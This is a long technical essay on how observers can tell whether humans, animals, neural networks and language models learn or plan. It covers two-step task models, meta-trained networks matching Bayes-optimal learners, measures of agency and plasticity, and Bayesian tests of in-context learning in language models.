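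The most convincing imitation of a planner is what Akam and colleagues call a latent-state learner. It keeps an estimate of the probability that blue is now the better screen. If the estimate starts at 50%, one reward on blue raises it to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Before each trial, the learner moves the estimate slightly back towards 50%, in case the screens have swapped. It then nearly always chooses Right if blue is probably better and Left if pink is. It never works out where a choice will lead. Yet the effect of earlier trials on its choices fades gradually, as with a planner, and it earns about as much as a planner in the reduced task.

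Both imitations rely on the location of a reward to indicate which first choice is better. This relationship takes long experience to discover and is strongest when the payoffs differ widely. Animals in these experiments often get long training and widely differing payoffs. Most people in the original task get neither, and they have also been told how the task works, so Akam and colleagues thought these strategies unlikely to explain most of the human results. But the latent-state learner looked much like a planner in the original task too.

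One remedy is to swap the transitions as well as the payoffs, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A reward on blue then favours Right at some times and Left at others. A planner only has to keep track of where each choice leads. A latent-state learner has to distinguish four hidden situations instead of two, because it must also track which way the transitions run. It could still imitate a planner with enough training, but it would have much more to learn.

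A swap that the learner has never experienced distinguishes a planner from a latent-state learner more clearly. If Left suddenly starts leading to blue, a planner that notices the change can use it at once, but the latent-state learner would keep choosing Right whenever blue is better.

Planning can also look model-free. Akam and colleagues mention proposals that people who seem model-free are planning whole sequences of actions. Someone who treats "Left, then the top option" as a single unit and repeats it after a reward will choose Left again even if the transition was rare.

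### A frozen network with the signature of planning

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) found the signature in an artificial neural network. The network was recurrent, meaning that its activity at one step carries information into the next. At each step, it received the current state of the task, its last action and its last reward. The researchers trained it on a two-step task with a model-free algorithm that adjusted the network's connection strengths, or weights. They then froze the weights and tested the network, which produced the stay probabilities of a model-based learner. They found this result in eight separate training runs.

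A model-free algorithm produced the network and was no longer running during the test, but an observer who saw only the test might have concluded that planning produced it. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), described the behaviour as reflecting model-based control only "if interpreted following standard practice in neuroscience".

It isn't clear that the trained network plans, either. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained a network in a similar way and examined how its preference between the two first choices changed after each kind of trial. The changes resembled those of a learner that estimates which screen is better, like Akam's latent-state learner, rather than those of a model-based learner. The match was close, but the network's response also depended slightly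 on older trials.

So the signature rules out a learner that only strengthens its rewarded first choices, provided the analysis corrects for earlier preferences, but it does not prove that the learner plans. The same applies when language models do the task. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) took the signature as evidence that GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach, and *CogBench* (2024) uses the task to score the "model-basedness" of language models. The choices show that the model's response to a reward depended on the path that led to it, but a habit could also produce this pattern.

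### Fitting and comparing rules

Stay probabilities use only a small part of the record. Researchers can use all of it by asking how probable each candidate rule makes the learner's actual choices. To do this they have to turn values into probabilities, usually with the formula

P(Right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × (value of Right − value of Left)))

where a larger *β* means that the learner picks the higher value more consistently. In the worked trial, with *β* = 5, the model-based rule gives Right a probability of 0.62 and the model-free rule gives it 0.22. If the person then chooses Right, this one trial favours the model-based rule by a factor of 2.8. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices gives the likelihood of the rule. Researchers adjust each rule's parameters, such as *β* and the learning rate, until its likelihood is as high as possible, and then compare the rules.

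Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid, in which the value of each first choice is

*w* × model-based value + (1 − *w*) × model-free value

The median *w* was 0.39. In the worked trial, with the same *β*, a person with this *w* would choose Left again with a probability of 0.64. The hybrid explained the group's choices better than either rule alone. It is still a standard point of comparison; *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a three-parameter version as a baseline. But *w* measures a mixture of planning and habit only if people's choices do come from those two processes, and Daw and colleagues did not include a latent-state learner among the models they compared.

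A rule with extra parameters can fit better just by matching chance patterns in the data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) guards against this by penalising each parameter. With 201 choices, an extra parameter must raise the likelihood by a factor of about 14 to improve the BIC. Researchers can also test held-out prediction by fitting the rule to some of the trials and scoring it on the others, or run the fitted rule as a simulated subject and check that its choices show the same patterns as the real ones. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) describes using BIC and simulated subjects to assess rules that a language model proposed.

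None of these scores shows whether the method would find the right rule. To test that, researchers simulate choices from each candidate rule, fit all the candidates to each simulated record, and check that the rule that produced the record scores best. Akam and colleagues ran this recovery test with five learners, including the planner and the latent-state learner, and the right one scored best every time. However, they had 100,000 simulated trials from each learner, and the differences were small, particularly in the original task. With 201 trials from a person who may be mixing several strategies, the test could easily fail.

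Passing a recovery test also shows only that the method can tell the candidate rules apart. If the true rule is not among them, the method will still pick one of them. Some rules can't be told apart with any amount of data, like Moore's indistinguishable machines. For example, a learner that counts each coin as 2 and has a *β* of 2.5 makes every choice with the same probability as one that counts each coin as 1 and has a *β* of 5, if its starting values are also twice as large.

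### Very small networks

All these methods require researchers to propose candidate rules. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) points out that the real rules may not take any form researchers have thought of. Ji-An and colleagues therefore let small recurrent networks find the rule. These networks learned to predict the next choice of a particular animal or person, whereas Wang's network had learned to earn rewards.

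Most of the networks had between one and four units. After each trial, each unit computes its new activity from the last choice, the screen, the reward and the network's previous activity. The units' activities together determine the probability of each choice. A network with two units carries only two numbers from one trial to the next. The researchers split each animal's record into ten parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other nine.

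Their eight datasets included 15,500 trials from two monkeys, 33,957 two-step trials from four rats, and the original two-step task with 1,961 people. The networks predicted the animals' choices better than all of the more than 30 older models the researchers tried, though sometimes only by a modest margin. Two units were enough to predict the monkeys and rats. Predicting mice in a task with swapping transitions took four, and predicting people took between 5 and 20. The number of units needed is an estimate of how much a learner has to remember about its past for an observer to predict it well.

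This flexibility requires more data. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for the older models, and needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform them. People in these datasets completed only 150 to 200 trials each. For them, the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large network's predictions.

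A one-unit network is simple enough to plot, with the present preference on one axis and the change after each kind of trial on the other. Ji-An and colleagues used such a plot to compare a monkey with two older rules in a task where the payoffs of two options swap. A latent-state learner treats a missing reward on one option as if it were a reward on the other. A model-free learner drifts towards no preference. The monkey's network behaved more like the model-free learner but had features that neither rule has, such as a learning rate that varied with the strength of the preference.

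In the two-step task, the networks showed that several rats and mice moved towards indifference between Left and Right after a reward that followed a rare transition. These trials are supposed to separate the two rules, but the animals neither strengthened the choice they had just made, as the model-free rule predicts, nor came to prefer the other one, as planning predicts. None of the older models had this shift towards indifference. It was stronger in the animals that earned more rewards, so it is probably not just noise.

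Ji-An and colleagues also ran recovery tests, in which they fitted small networks to the choices of simulated model-free, model-based and latent-state learners. The networks predicted the choices as well as the true rule did, and the best network had the right number of units.

### Programs found by automated search

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, searched for rules in the form of short computer programs. The search works as follows:

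1. A language model receives some existing programs and writes a modified version.
2. For each subject, a separate procedure finds the values of the program's parameters that best fit half of the sessions.
3. The program's score is how well it then predicts the other half.
4. The best programs go back to the language model for further changes.

According to a summary by Deep Paper, the data came from 862 people, 20 rats and 347 fruit flies, all choosing between options with uncertain rewards. For each species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing model.

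Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, extended the method to five datasets, including one from rats in a two-step task. They measured the typical probability that a program gives to the choice the subject actually made, and compared it with the best handcrafted model:

| Subjects and task | Average gain, in percentage points |
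|---|---|
| People, simple choice task | 5.8 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 |
| Fruit flies, simple choice task | 0.51 |
| Rats, simple choice task | 0.50 |
| Monkeys, simple choice task | 0.47 |

A difference of half a percentage point is hard to notice on any one trial, but it accumulates over many. If one rule typically gives the actual choice a probability of 70% and another gives it 70.5%, a sequence of 1,000 choices is about 1,200 times as probable under the second rule.

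### Is the recovered rule the only one?

A good score doesn't show that a program works the same way the animal does, because many different programs can score well. Of the 58 programs that Kasenberg and colleagues evaluated across the five datasets, 54 predicted choices significantly better than the handcrafted model. They included long, repetitive programs and versions that a language model had simplified. The simplest were easier to understand than the handcrafted models, according to a standard estimate of the effort a programmer would need. The best-fitting programs also predicted about as well, on average, as neural networks with a completely different internal structure.

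Researchers can narrow down the possible learning rules by working out what a program implies and checking it separately. When Kasenberg and colleagues removed parts of the programs for human choices, they found that the latest reward could replace the chosen option's old value, although the programs had seemed to adjust that value gradually. Older rewards raised the value of the options that the person had not chosen. These updates imply that a high reward on the last trial makes people repeat a choice, while high rewards before that make them switch. Standard learning rules predict that older rewards also encourage repetition. The researchers checked the data and found the pattern that the programs implied.

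*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) also challenges rules that update a single value step by step. It finds that successful models of human choices need separate, flexible memories of the past. When different methods agree on a feature of the rule, as they do here, that feature becomes more credible, even if its exact form remains uncertain.

Even if an observer knew the exact rule a rat uses to choose in the two-step task, whether the rat changes its policy or follows a fixed one would still depend on whether its past trials count as part of the input.

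## A network with fixed weights that behaves like a learner

After Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights, it kept adjusting its choices in response to rewards, entirely through changes in its internal activity. Researchers can investigate such a network more thoroughly than a rat. They can choose tasks for which mathematicians have worked out the best possible learner, compare the network's behaviour with that learner's, and look inside the network to see whether it works the same way.

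### Predicting a bent coin

In a prediction game, each round uses a new bent coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The player sees up to 20 tosses and, before each one, gives a probability of heads. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to the side that came up. A player who gives heads 90% receives a penalty of 0.11 if the coin lands heads and 2.3 if it lands tails.

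The strategy with the lowest average penalty is

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After 3 heads and 1 tail, the formula gives 4/6, or about 67%, because it adds one head and one tail to the observed counts. In rounds that start with 3 heads and 1 tail, the next toss is heads two-thirds of the time. Predicting 67% therefore gives an average log loss of 0.637, compared with 0.654 for predicting the observed frequency of 75%.

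This strategy is Bayes-optimal. It starts with the correct probabilities for the different kinds of coin and updates them by Bayes' rule after every toss. The latent-state learner in the two-step task revises its estimate similarly. If there were only two kinds of coin, equally common, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, one head would raise the probability of the first kind from 50% to 80%. The predicted chance of heads on the next toss, which is the average of the two coins' rates weighted by their probabilities, would rise from 50% to 68%. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that such a weighted average is an adaptive strategy even though its formula never changes, because the data change the probabilities used as its weights.

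Ortega and colleagues also explain why a neural network can learn this strategy without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. During training, the network plays many rounds, and an algorithm adjusts its connection weights to reduce the penalty. In rounds that begin with 3 heads and 1 tail, the next toss is heads 4/6 of the time, so training pushes the network's prediction towards 4/6. The same happens for every other history. The finished network should therefore behave as if it had a probabilistic model of the coins, and its internal activity should carry the counts or something equivalent. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning because the network trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

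### Comparing behaviour

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this theory on 14 tasks. In ten, a recurrent network predicted coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice or continuous measurements. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payoffs (a bandit task). Each round had 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights and compared them with the Bayes-optimal learner. During a test round, the weights stayed fixed and only the activity of the memory layer changed.

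For the prediction tasks, they measured the distance between the two sets of predictions. If the Bayes-optimal learner gives heads a probability of *p* and the network gives it *q*, the distance is

*p* × ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This distance is the average extra penalty for predicting *q* when the right answer is *p*. When *p* is 4/6, the distance is 0.0006 for a prediction of 65% and 0.057 for a prediction of 50%. The researchers added the distances over the 20 steps and averaged the totals over 500 rounds.

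Bandit tasks have more than one optimal strategy, because it makes no difference which of two identical machines a player tries first. The researchers therefore compared average rewards on these tasks. The Bayes-optimal player chooses the machine with the higher Gittins index, a number that reflects both the machine's record and what another try could reveal.

After training, the networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal learner in both kinds of task. In the plotted examples, they also kept performing well up to step 30, although they had trained only on rounds of 20 steps. Networks without a recurrent memory, which saw only a short window of recent observations, did much worse.

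The evidence is stronger for the prediction tasks than for the bandits. Equal rewards show that the network chose about as well as possible, but two players can earn the same amount with different choices. In the original two-step task, the simulated planner and model-free learner chose differently and earned the same amount.

### Comparing internal states

Two systems can also behave identically but work differently inside. For example, two boxes could play the coin game for up to 20 tosses. One counts heads and tails and applies the formula, so it can reach 231 different pairs of counts. The other looks up the formula's predictions in a table with an entry for every possible sequence of tosses, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,151 entries.

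To compare such systems, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. Machine A can simulate machine B if every state of B has a counterpart in A that gives the same output and still matches it after any further input. The counting box can simulate the table, because every sequence has a pair of counts. The reverse fails because the counting box can reach the state "one head and one tail" by two routes, so that state would need two counterparts in the table, "heads then tails" and "tails then heads".

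The networks have continuous states, so the researchers looked for an approximate match:

1. They gave the same inputs to a network and the Bayes-optimal learner, and recorded the states of both.
2. They trained a separate network to translate one system's states into the other's.
3. On new rounds, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones.
4. They put the translated states into the other system and compared its outputs with the original outputs.
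5. They repeated the procedure in the opposite direction.

Translating from the trained networks to the Bayes-optimal learner worked well for both states and outputs. In the opposite direction, the states usually matched but the outputs often did not. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep some unnecessary distinctions. For example, a network may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the Bayes-optimal learner is in the same state after both. Training does not favor merging the network's two states, because the best prediction is the same either way.

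The matching states are weaker evidence than they seem, because untrained networks with random weights often matched about as well as trained ones. This is probably because a large random network enters a different state after almost every history. The state then identifies the history, like a position in the table, and the translating network can count the heads itself. A good match shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it. The outputs are a stricter test, because the system that receives a translated state has to produce the right prediction from it.

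Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied the test to six kinds of task, including bandits with changing payoffs. They compared standard networks, which learned only from rewards, with networks that also had to predict their next observation and reward. Both kinds earned close to the maximum in most tasks, but the Bayes-optimal states again translated poorly into the standard networks' memory layers. A network can therefore behave near-optimally without having a compact summary of its past. The predictive networks had a narrow layer whose states came closer to the Bayes-optimal ones.

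The two kinds of network also behaved differently in harder tasks, such as a bandit with 11 options. One of the first ten options paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The 11th paid at most 1, but the amount showed which option paid 5. A payment of 0.3, for instance, meant option 3. The standard networks learned to try the 11th option but did not use its information consistently. Only the predictive networks learned the optimal strategy.

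Another task had a tiger behind one of two doors and treasure behind the other, and the tiger could move. Before choosing a door, the network could listen for the tiger, which lowered its score but gave the right answer 70% of the time in training. When the researchers raised this to 80%, the predictive networks scored −16 on average and the standard ones −26. An outside observer can therefore sometimes find a difference between two networks by changing the task. Here, though, the standard networks had already done worse on the harder version they trained on.

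### Which of the two boxes learns?

Within 20 tosses, no outside observer can tell the counting box from the table. A 21st toss would distinguish them, because the table has no entry for it, but a larger table would pass that test. Knowing the size of the box's memory could rule out some tables, but an observer can't learn that size from inputs and outputs. Mikulik's prediction networks, for example, had roughly 10,000 weights, which is too few to store two million unrelated predictions.

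It is hard to defend the common view that the counting box learns about the coin while the table box merely looks up answers. The table box has to remember its place in the table, which records the order of the tosses as well as the counts, so it stores more about the coin than the counting box does. Someone prepared both the table and the formula in advance, and each box has a fixed response to every possible sequence of tosses.

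Both boxes learn, judging by their behaviour. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Each box starts by predicting 50%, which has an average penalty of 0.69. After 18 heads in 20 tosses, it predicts 19/22, or 86%, which has an average penalty of 0.33, close to the minimum of 0.325. A different coin would usually have led to a different prediction, so experience caused the change. With the penalty as the standard of success, both boxes are adaptive relative to the set of constant predictions, such as "always 50%" and "always 86%", but not relative to the set of policies that assign a prediction to every sequence of tosses.

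Zadeh advised engineers to ask what a system adapts to, and this matters for the boxes too. After 10 heads in a row, they predict heads with a probability of 92%. If someone then secretly swaps the coin for one that always lands tails, the boxes need 10 more tosses to get back to 50%. A person would probably suspect a swap much sooner. The formula treats all the tosses as coming from one coin, and no sequence of tosses will change that. A frozen network that has learned the formula has the same limitation, but its designers could remove it by training the network on rounds in which the coin sometimes changes. The frozen network adapts to the coin, and the network together with its training algorithm can also adapt to the game.

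### Any agent can be described as switching

The dependence on a set of policies extends beyond the coin game. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* treats an agent as a function that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Its Theorem 3.1 states that any agent, in any environment, behaves exactly as if it were using its history to switch between "base" policies in some set. There are infinitely many such sets that do not include the agent itself.

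A lamp that is always on shows how the proof works. Policy A turns the lamp on in even-numbered seconds and off in odd-numbered ones, and policy B does the opposite. A lamp that follows A in even seconds and B in odd seconds is always on, so a lamp with a fixed policy of staying on behaves exactly like one that changes its policy every second.

The general proof works by numbering all the histories that can occur. Policy A matches the agent after even-numbered histories and differs from it after odd-numbered ones, and policy B does the reverse. Neither policy is identical to the agent, but following A after even-numbered histories and B after odd-numbered ones reproduces the agent exactly. The same construction works with three policies that each match the agent after every third history, with four policies, and so on, so there are infinitely many such sets of policies.

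These descriptions are contrived. Nobody can write down policies A and B without already knowing what the agent does after every history, so the description cannot help predict the agent's behavior. The theorem shows that being able to describe a system as switching between policies is not evidence that it learns. It does not show that the lamp learns in any useful sense. The same system can always be described as following one fixed policy, because an agent is by definition a function of its history.

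Once someone has chosen a set of base policies, the paper's question is whether the agent ever settles on one of them for good. If the base policies are constant predictions, the coin formula never settles, because every toss changes its prediction. After 100 tosses, each further toss changes it by less than one percentage point, so an observer who rounds to whole percentages may see no change for a long time. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and set of policies, whether the agent will ever settle, even given a complete description of all three. An outside observer has only a finite record, and any period without change may be temporary.

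In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues use the theorem in a broader argument. They take agency to require a boundary, actions that originate within it, a goal, and adaptivity. They argue that an observer can judge each of these only after making certain choices, which they call a reference frame. For adaptivity, the observer chooses which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Whether the network appears to adapt also depends on where the observer draws the boundary. If it encloses the whole recurrent network, the response to a head depends on earlier tosses. If it encloses only the final layers, whose input is the memory layer's activity, the same input always produces the same prediction. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame for later work.

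They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but it isn't arbitrary for an observer with a purpose. Someone who wrote down the box's prediction ten tosses ago needs to know whether it still holds, so the relevant policies are constant predictions. An inspector who has tested the box on many sequences needs to know whether it will respond to them in the same way next year. The relevant policies are then functions of the whole sequence, and a change of policy would be a reason to repeat the tests.

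### Measuring the influence of observations

An observer might hope to avoid choosing a set of policies by measuring how strongly a system's observations influence its actions, as the plasticity measure of Abel and colleagues does. In symbols, plasticity is the sum, over all steps, of

I(observations so far; current action | earlier actions)

where I is mutual information and the bar means that the observer already knows the earlier actions.

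To see what this measures, suppose that three boxes watch 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After each toss, they guess the next one:

| Box | Plasticity over 20 guesses | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses heads | 0 bits | 90% |
| Guesses whichever side came up last | 9.4 bits | 82% |
| Guesses whichever side has come up more often, or heads after a tie | about 0.7 bits | 89% |

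The box that copies the last toss stores only that toss and follows the same reactive policy throughout, yet it has by far the highest score. Abel and colleagues use similar policies in their proofs. One policy takes one action after a particular observation and a different action after any other, which shows that a deterministic agent can have plasticity above zero. Another reaches the highest possible plasticity by copying its observations. The box that tracks the majority learns which side is more common, but its score is low because it soon guesses heads nearly every time.

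A box that reports the formula's probability instead of a guess scores 9.4 bits, the same as the copying box. Its prediction rises after every head and falls after every tail, so an observer can recover every toss from the predictions. Plasticity therefore cannot distinguish a system that accumulates evidence from one that reacts only to the latest event. Abel and colleagues intended it to measure influence, which it does, and did not propose it as a test of learning.

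The score also depends on the environment. The same copying box scores 20 bits with a fair coin and none with a two-headed one. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, which is how much the environment's outputs influence the agent.

They also prove a limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and its own empowerment over the same period. They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the light goes on and off at random, and at the other the lever controls it completely. The random light gives the mouse the most new information, while the light it controls gives it none. An agent that learns to control its surroundings may therefore lose plasticity.

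### Choosing the simpler description

An observer can also choose between descriptions by preferring the simpler one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a method for deciding whether a system is better described as an agent that pursues a goal or as a device that maps inputs to outputs. The paper does not compare learners with fixed policies, but the difficulty is the same, because any behaviour fits both descriptions.

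Their method starts by giving the two descriptions equal probability. It then calculates how probable the observed actions are under each, averaged over all the devices or all the goals that the observer considers possible. If *D* is the average for devices and *A* the average for agents, the probability that the system is an agent is *A*/(*A* + *D*). Averaging penalises flexibility, because a class of devices that could produce almost any behaviour gives each behaviour only a small probability.

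Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The method gave these results:

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
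|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Moves at random | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Changes destination on the way, if agents may not change goals | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |

The random path shows that the method favours one description even when both are poor. The last two rows concern the same path, but the verdict reverses because the researchers added another kind of agent to the comparison. An observer who compared learners with fixed policies would also have to choose which kinds of change to include.

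The method handles contrived descriptions like that of the lamp well. In the version with changing goals, the probability of a switch at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1). If the same rule governed the lamp's policies, the probability of ten switches in the first ten steps would be about 1 in 40 million, compared with 1 in 11 for no switches, so "always on" would easily be the better description. As with the homeostat, a description with switches is worthwhile only if the switches are rare and improve the predictions.

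Simplicity also favours the coin formula over the table. In the most general version of the method, a device's description is a computer program, and each extra bit in the program halves its initial probability. The formula needs a much shorter program than a table of two million predictions, so an observer would infer the formula. If the box actually contained the table, the observer would still predict every output correctly, despite being wrong about the mechanism.

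It is harder to tell whether the formula describes a learner or a fixed function, because "start at 50% and revise the estimate after every toss" and "apply this function to the list of tosses" are about equally short. Orseau and colleagues similarly say that a thermostat can be described about as simply by a rule for when to heat as by a goal of keeping the room at a certain temperature. They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go. "It wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights, so description length strongly favors describing the network as an agent. But the network is entirely reactive, so favoring the agent description is not evidence of learning.

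The answer also depends on the language in which the observer writes the descriptions, because a program that is short in one programming language may be longer in another. The difference is at most the length of a translator between the languages. A long record can outweigh it, but only if the programs being compared make different predictions.

Orseau and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their comparison. If the possible devices include every computer program, some of them contain an interpreter that can run any agent. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most the length of the interpreter, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the record.

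They suggest weakening this effect by also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But their method does not penalise the calculations agents need to plan, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of each goal twice. This is reasonable, but it means the prior that decides the question depends partly on the researchers' view of which systems should count as agents.

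For the coin formula, the descriptions "learner" and "fixed function" give the same prediction after every sequence of tosses, so an observer's prior odds between them never change, no matter how many tosses they see.

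## Language models that learn from examples in a prompt

The networks that learned the coin formula had trained only on coins, whereas a language model trains on text about almost everything. Users can then show it a task by putting examples in the prompt. If its answers improve, researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the context (the text the model is processing) changes.

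Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth without a label. A model that labels the fifth correctly may have learned how to label reviews from the examples, which is called task learning. Or it may already have been able to judge reviews, and used the examples only to identify the task and which words to answer with. This is called task recognition, which *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes as using knowledge from training to solve a task identified in the examples. The difference matters for unusual tasks, because recognition works only for tasks that resemble something in the training text.

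### Random and reversed labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks with 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples still helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. Random labels contain no information about how to match inputs to labels, so the models must have had that ability already.

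The experiment shows that the models did not need the labels, but they might still have been able to use them. A learner can ignore random labels and still follow reversed ones. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the opposite one, and expects only 60% of labels to follow whichever meaning applies, since people often label things carelessly. Each label then multiplies the odds by 1.5 if it fits the usual meaning and divides them by 1.5 if it fits the opposite one. Roughly half of 16 random labels will fit each meaning, so the odds will nearly always still favour the usual one. After 16 reversed labels, the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of the opposite meaning.

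In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on the examples in the prompt. Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large ones tended to follow the examples and call good reviews "negative". The large models also did better when the researchers replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar".

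Reversed labels are a version of the conflicting-tasks test for human operators, because the same review needs opposite answers in the two conditions. A model that passes must be using the labels in the prompt. With two labels, however, the prompt has to supply only one bit of information, which is the word that goes with each kind of review. The ability to tell the two kinds apart comes from training. The reversal may also be familiar, since the training text probably includes games in which people say the opposite of what they mean.

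A clearer test of task learning would use a task the model cannot have seen in training, but an outside observer seldom knows what the training text contained. Some researchers get around this by checking whether a model combines evidence as a particular theory of in-context learning requires. Others train small models themselves on tasks they choose.

### The martingale test

Researchers have tested the Bayesian theory more than any other. According to this theory, a model starts with a probability for each of many possible tasks and revises these probabilities as it reads the examples. Recognition and learning are then the same calculation, but recognition covers a short list of familiar tasks and learning covers a very broad range.

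Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a test of this theory from the martingale property. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. If a model has seen *n* observations, the property requires that

P(observation *n* + 1 is *z*, given the first *n*) = P(observation *n* + *k* is *z*, given the first *n*)

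for every value *z* and every *k*. The prediction for the next observation has to match the prediction for any later one. An observer can check this by letting the model make up the observations in between.

The coin formula has the property. After 3 heads and 1 tail, it gives heads a probability of 4/6. Suppose the next toss is drawn from this prediction instead of from the coin. The toss is heads with probability 4/6, which raises the prediction to 5/7, and tails with probability 2/6, which lowers it to 4/7. The average new prediction is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 28/42, which is 4/6 again. The average should stay the same because a made-up toss gives no information about the coin.

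A predictor that gives heads a 60% chance after a head and 50% after a tail fails the test. If the last toss was heads, it predicts a 60% chance of heads on the next toss but 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56% on the one after. Its predictions might suit a process in which each result affects the next, so the test applies only to data whose order makes no difference, such as repeated tosses of one coin.

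Passing this test does not confirm the Bayesian account, although failing it refutes that account for data of this kind. For example, suppose a predictor moves its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards 1 after every head and a tenth of the way towards 0 after every tail. If its current probability is *p*, and the next toss is made up with probability *p* of heads, its average probability after that toss is 0.9*p* + 0.1*p* = *p*, so it passes. But it gives recent tosses more weight than old ones, so its prediction can change when the tosses are reordered, which would not happen with a Bayesian predictor for an ordinary coin. A predictor that always gives heads a 70% probability also passes, even though it learns nothing from the tosses.

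Falck and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest before deciding whether to stop early. If the generated results change the model's average prediction, the model has created evidence without any new data. The researchers call this an introspective hallucination.

Their main experiment used sequences of 0s and 1s in which 1 came up 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. It worked as follows:

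1. Put 50 observations in the prompt.
2. Let the model continue the sequence, many times over from the same prompt.
3. Check whether the average value drifts during the continuations, and whether each made-up value helps to predict later changes.
4. Compare the results with continuations from a Bayesian predictor, which also vary by chance.

Each new submission of the prompt works as a reset, so every continuation starts from the same point.

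The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Most models stayed within the range of the Bayesian predictor when they generated 25 further values, though GPT-4 often did not. More models went outside it when they generated 100. The violations were clearer with numbers scattered around a mean of −1. Every model tested on these except GPT-3.5 failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with short texts about patients who did or did not have a symptom and a disease.

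Another check was whether the models' uncertainty shrank as fast as a Bayesian predictor's. When a Bayesian predictor sees four times as many coin tosses, its uncertainty about the coin should roughly halve. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate, and they had also done best on the martingale test.

The failures over 100 values are weaker evidence than those over 25. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of abandoning the task, perhaps by starting to write something else, it will do so in 22% of the 25-value continuations and 63% of the 100-value ones. Falck and colleagues anticipated this problem, kept most of their tests short and removed outliers. They also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses because of their later training to follow instructions. If so, the test partly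 measures the effects of training done after a model has learned to predict text.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such failures refute an exact Bayesian account, but argue that the errors make predictions only slightly worse. They compared the prediction loss of Qwen2.5 models with that of a Bayesian predictor. After 256 coin tosses, the smaller model's loss was 0.020 bits per toss higher and the larger model's was 0.011 higher, while the lowest possible average loss for a fair coin is 1 bit per toss. Almost any sensible rule predicts well after 256 tosses, so their results for short sequences are more informative. On short sequences, the models were closer to the Bayesian predictor than to one that uses the observed frequencies, which gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

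Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, finding that models often start with poor expectations about a coin but revise them broadly as Bayes' rule requires. A Bayesian predictor with poor initial expectations would still pass the martingale test, so poor initial expectations cannot explain the failures that Falck and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible if the models follow Bayes' rule only approximately and the martingale test detects the deviations.

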